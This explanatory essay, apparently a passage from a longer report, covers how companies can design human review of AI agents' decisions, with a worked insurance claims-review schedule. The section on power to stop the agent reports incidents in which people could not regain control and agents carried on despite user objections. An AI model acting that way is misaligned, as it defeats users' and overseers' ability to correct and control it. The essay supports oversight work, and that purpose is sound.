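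This is good evidence that an organisation can move attention towards risky cases without missing more, but it didn't test the supervision of agents. A radiologist still read every scan, and the software scored scans rather than its own decisions. The marks on the images may also explain part of the gain.

On the desk with 1,200 outputs and time for 240 careful reviews, checking a random fifth catches only 12% of errors. If half of the errors fall in the fifth that a risk score ranks as riskiest, reviewing that fifth catches 30%. Errors also become 2.5 times as common in the reviewer's queue, which may make them easier to notice. The company should still pick some cases at random, perhaps 40 of the 240, because a risk score can't flag kinds of mistakes it wasn't built to detect.

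### Automatic checks and a second reviewer

Ordinary code can catch some errors without a human reviewer. It can check whether a refund exceeds the price, whether the shop has already paid it, and whether the order number belongs to that customer. Mitchell and colleagues propose such checks for anything that doesn't require judgement. The checks cost little and cover every case, but they leave reviewers with fewer and subtler errors to find. If 12 of the 1,200 outputs are faulty and the code catches seven, only five remain for the reviewer to find. This is another reason to combine automatic checks with choosing which outputs to review by risk.

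A second reviewer catches fewer errors than the first. If two people each catch 60% of errors and work independently, the first catches 60 errors in 100 and the second catches 24 of the remaining 40. In cases nobody has read, the second person would catch 60 in 100. A second reading is therefore the better use of time only when the case started out at least 2.5 times as likely to contain an error as an unread one, or when an error in it would do at least 2.5 times as much harm. MASAI's rule of giving only high-risk scans a second reader follows the same logic.

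Two reviewers looking at the same incomplete card will also tend to miss the same errors, so the combined 84% is optimistic. Software that reads the original documents may be a better second reader than a colleague who reads the agent's summary. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish screening study, an AI and one radiologist found at least as many cancers as two radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the ratio of cancers found by the first pair to those found by the second as 1.04, with a plausible range of 1.00 to 1.09.

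### Breaks, rotation and practice

Laboratory studies have found that a break can restore attention, but apparently nobody has measured this for people who review agents. Ten minutes off in every hour would reduce 240 reviews a day to 200, so the reviewer's hit rate would have to rise from 60% to 72% to catch as many errors as before. Breaks may still be worth providing because reviewing is tiring, but an employer shouldn't count on better attention to make up for the lost reviews.

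Rotating reviewers between checking work and doing it has some support from aviation research. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1996 flight-simulator experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, in which people caught more of the automation's failures after ten minutes of doing its task by hand. For a claims reviewer, the equivalent would be settling a few claims from scratch between batches of checking. Whether the effect lasts through months of office work is unknown.

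Regular practice without AI is only a proposal for this kind of job. The Polish colonoscopy study is a reason for caution, because if the software did weaken those doctors' skills, their frequent work without it didn't prevent the loss. The case for practice is stronger for beginners, who may otherwise never learn to decide a claim.

Mixing easy cases with hard ones is at an even earlier stage, since companies are still only considering it. Gartner's Jonathan Schmidt recommended varied tasks and breaks in comments to Customer Experience Dive. But if AI agents take every easy call, none are left to mix in, so the company has to hold some back for staff. A three-minute call that an AI agent could have handled takes as much staff time as a three-minute break, though new staff can learn from the call.

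### What reviewers asked for

Faas and colleagues asked people who had checked AI output to design a better job. The 12 participants were computer science students and psychology researchers aged 20 to 32, and all had graded student work before. They worked in groups of three, and each group met twice for two hours. In the first session they checked the AI's grades, then sorted their experiences and needs into themes. In the second they built paper models of the screen they would have liked. The researchers coded the recordings and compared the themes with the SMART model of work design.

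Participants wanted to know what their role was, understand how the AI reached its grades, contribute something meaningful, and have contact with other people. From these needs and the SMART model, the researchers derived twelve points for designers to consider:

- Stimulation: a variety of skills, and a meaningful contribution.
- Mastery: an understanding of the AI, an understanding of the reviewer's own role, and feedback.
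- Autonomy: choice over when to review and how.
- Relationships: contact with other reviewers, with the people affected, and with the AI.
- Tolerable demands: a manageable workload, and a clear division between the person's tasks and the AI's.

Two of the groups left the "accept" button for individual answers out of their designs, because approving each answer drew them back into grading everything. One of them also separated finding errors from correcting them. Another group wanted a "Board of Shame" for strange student answers, so that tutors would have something to talk about. One group presented the AI as a dancing penguin, but the researchers warn that human-like or friendly designs may bias the reviewer.

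One participant looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, and enjoyed the task more than the rest of the group did. Another took away points the AI had awarded too generously, and felt bad about it. In insurance, reviewing proposed refusals may be more satisfying for the same reason, as well as more important to customers.

None of the designs was tested in a trial. The participants had spent only twenty minutes on the task and didn't do it for a living, so the study offers ideas for designing reviewers' jobs but does not show that those ideas work. Leaving out the "accept" button suits someone who audits a batch, but it is impossible where a person has to decide each case.

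### Power to stop the agent and change it

Reviewers need to be able to act on the problems their screens reveal. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 incidents. In 42 of them, people recognised a problem and tried to stop the agent, overrule it or hand over the case, but didn't regain control. In 25 of those, the agent carried on although the user had objected. Something had already gone wrong in all these incidents, so the counts don't measure how often stopping an agent fails in ordinary use. The failures are still good reason for a company to test its stop button before it needs it.

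On a refund desk, a representative who sees the agent misread three photos in a row should be able to pause that kind of refund without asking a manager. The pause must also hold payments already in the queue. Some pauses will be unnecessary and delay customers' money for an hour or so, but that is a small harm compared with sending hundreds of wrong payments.

Volume targets can undo all of this. Suppose an approval takes 90 seconds and a rejection takes five minutes because the reviewer has to explain it. Twelve rejections a day then take 42 extra minutes, and a reviewer with a fixed target of 240 cases can make up that time only by hurrying or approving more. A fairer target would credit each decision with the time it needs and leave some hours free for difficult cases. Mitchell and colleagues go further and propose removing volume targets altogether. This proposal has also not been tested,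 though Cigna's productivity scores are a clear example of what to avoid.

Reviewers' corrections should be used to improve the agent. A reviewer who rejects a refund should record what was wrong, someone with authority over the agent's procedure should read that record, and the reviewer should hear what changed. In the study of machine-tool operators, machines ran better when operators could fix faults themselves, which indirectly supports giving reviewers some authority over the procedure. For example, experienced reviewers could edit parts of it and rerun old cases to see the effect.

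The company should be more careful about training the agent on approvals than on rejections. A rejection with a reason contains information, but a reviewer may approve something only because they are tired. Training on unaudited approvals would risk the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

### Why review routine cases at all?

The strongest alternative to improving the review job is to do much less routine review. Software would monitor the agent, people would audit a sample of its decisions, and customers who disagreed with a decision would reach someone with time to look at it. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a study of content moderation, points out that helping people with each decision can't scale, because a person still has to make every one. Under its approach, the AI makes a large number of the decisions itself.

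It is hard to know which decisions are safe to release without expert review. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) offers a method for systems in which one AI writes an answer and another scores it and sends weak answers back for revision. Before launch, experts grade a set of answers that the system would have released. A statistical test then identifies which combinations of passing score and number of attempts keep the error rate below the company's limit. The company uses whichever of these combinations releases the most answers and sends the remaining answers to an expert.

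If 5% of the answers released under a rule were wrong, the chance that 59 in a row would all be right is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. So if experts mark 59 answers and find no errors, the company can be 95% confident that the rule's error rate is below 5%. To be equally confident that it is below 1%, the company needs 299 correct answers in a row. At 90 seconds per answer, marking takes about an hour and a half for 59 answers and seven and a half hours for 299. A company that compares several rules needs to mark more answers for each, because one of the rules may pass by luck.

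Cho and Sun tested the method on questions about financial reports with a limit of 5%. As experts marked more answers, the share that could skip review rose from 2.5% to 24.17%, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules, which released answers with consistently high scores, either broke the limit or released at most 1.3% of answers. An AI's confidence is therefore a poor guide until someone has checked it against correct answers. Even with the better method, experts still had to review about three quarters of the answers. The guarantee no longer holds once the company updates the agent or starts receiving different cases.

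A company is better off dropping routine review when errors cost less than finding them, it can reverse a mistake, and the person affected will notice the mistake and can easily complain. The law must also allow the company to drop review, and the company must keep doing random audits so that it learns when the agent gets worse. Small refunds usually meet these conditions. If an agent refunds $50 instead of $60, the customer will probably notice and the shop can send the rest.

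Insurers often can't rely on appeals or monitoring software to catch wrongly refused claims. Customers may assume the refusal is correct, and those who need the money most may be least able to appeal. The software can share the AI agent's blind spots; for example, both may misread the same photo. Insurers therefore still need people to review these decisions before customers receive them, and must give those reviewers a job they can do well.

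### A claims-review job, redesigned

An insurer that covers goods broken in the post might use an agent that proposes 1,200 decisions a week for each reviewer: 1,000 payments of up to $100, 80 larger payments and 120 refusals. The reviewer now approves or rejects all of them at 90 seconds each. That takes 30 hours of a 40-hour week, and breaks and meetings take up the other ten.

In the new job, code checks every decision, and small payments that pass go out without approval unless a risk score picks them for review. The same 30 hours look like this:

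| Activity | Cases a week | Time per case | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding proposed refusals | 120 | 5 minutes | 10 |
| Deciding larger payments | 80 | 3 minutes | 4 |
| Checking small payments, 80 by risk and 40 at random | 120 | 90 seconds | 3 |
| Settling claims the agent couldn't finish | 8 | 30 minutes | 4 |
| Hearing appeals against colleagues' decisions | 9 | 20 minutes | 3 |
| Deciding claims before seeing the agent's answer | 12 | 15 minutes | 3 |
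| Reporting recurring errors and changing the procedure | | | 2 |
| Reserve for difficult cases | | | 1 |

Refusals get the most time because a mistake there hurts the customer, who may never challenge it. The reviewer sees the photo and the policy before the agent's reasons. The 12 claims the reviewer decides independently keep them in practice, and disagreements with the agent may expose errors nobody was looking for. Appeals and unfinished claims, which other teams used to handle, bring the reviewer into contact with customers and show what the agent gets wrong.

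The reviewer checks small payments in half-hour blocks spread over the week and can pause any type of payment. The insurer sets no target for the number of cases. It judges the team by how many planted errors the team catches and how many of the team's decisions are overturned on appeal.

The drawback is that 880 small payments a week go out without a human check. If 1% are wrong by $60 each and a reviewer would have caught 60% of those errors, the insurer loses about $317 a week by not checking them. Checking them would take 22 hours and cost $660 at $30 an hour. The random checks are meant to show whether the error rate is still 1%. One reviewer's 40 random checks a week are too few for that, but a team of ten would find about 10 errors in four weeks if the rate were still 1%, and about 19 if it had doubled.

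The schedule as a whole is untested, so the insurer could try it with half of its reviewers first. Cutting staff could easily ruin it. The first five activities in the table take 24 of each reviewer's 30 hours. If the insurer cut the team from ten reviewers to eight, the same casework would fill all 30 hours, leaving no time for independent decisions, changes to the procedure or difficult cases.
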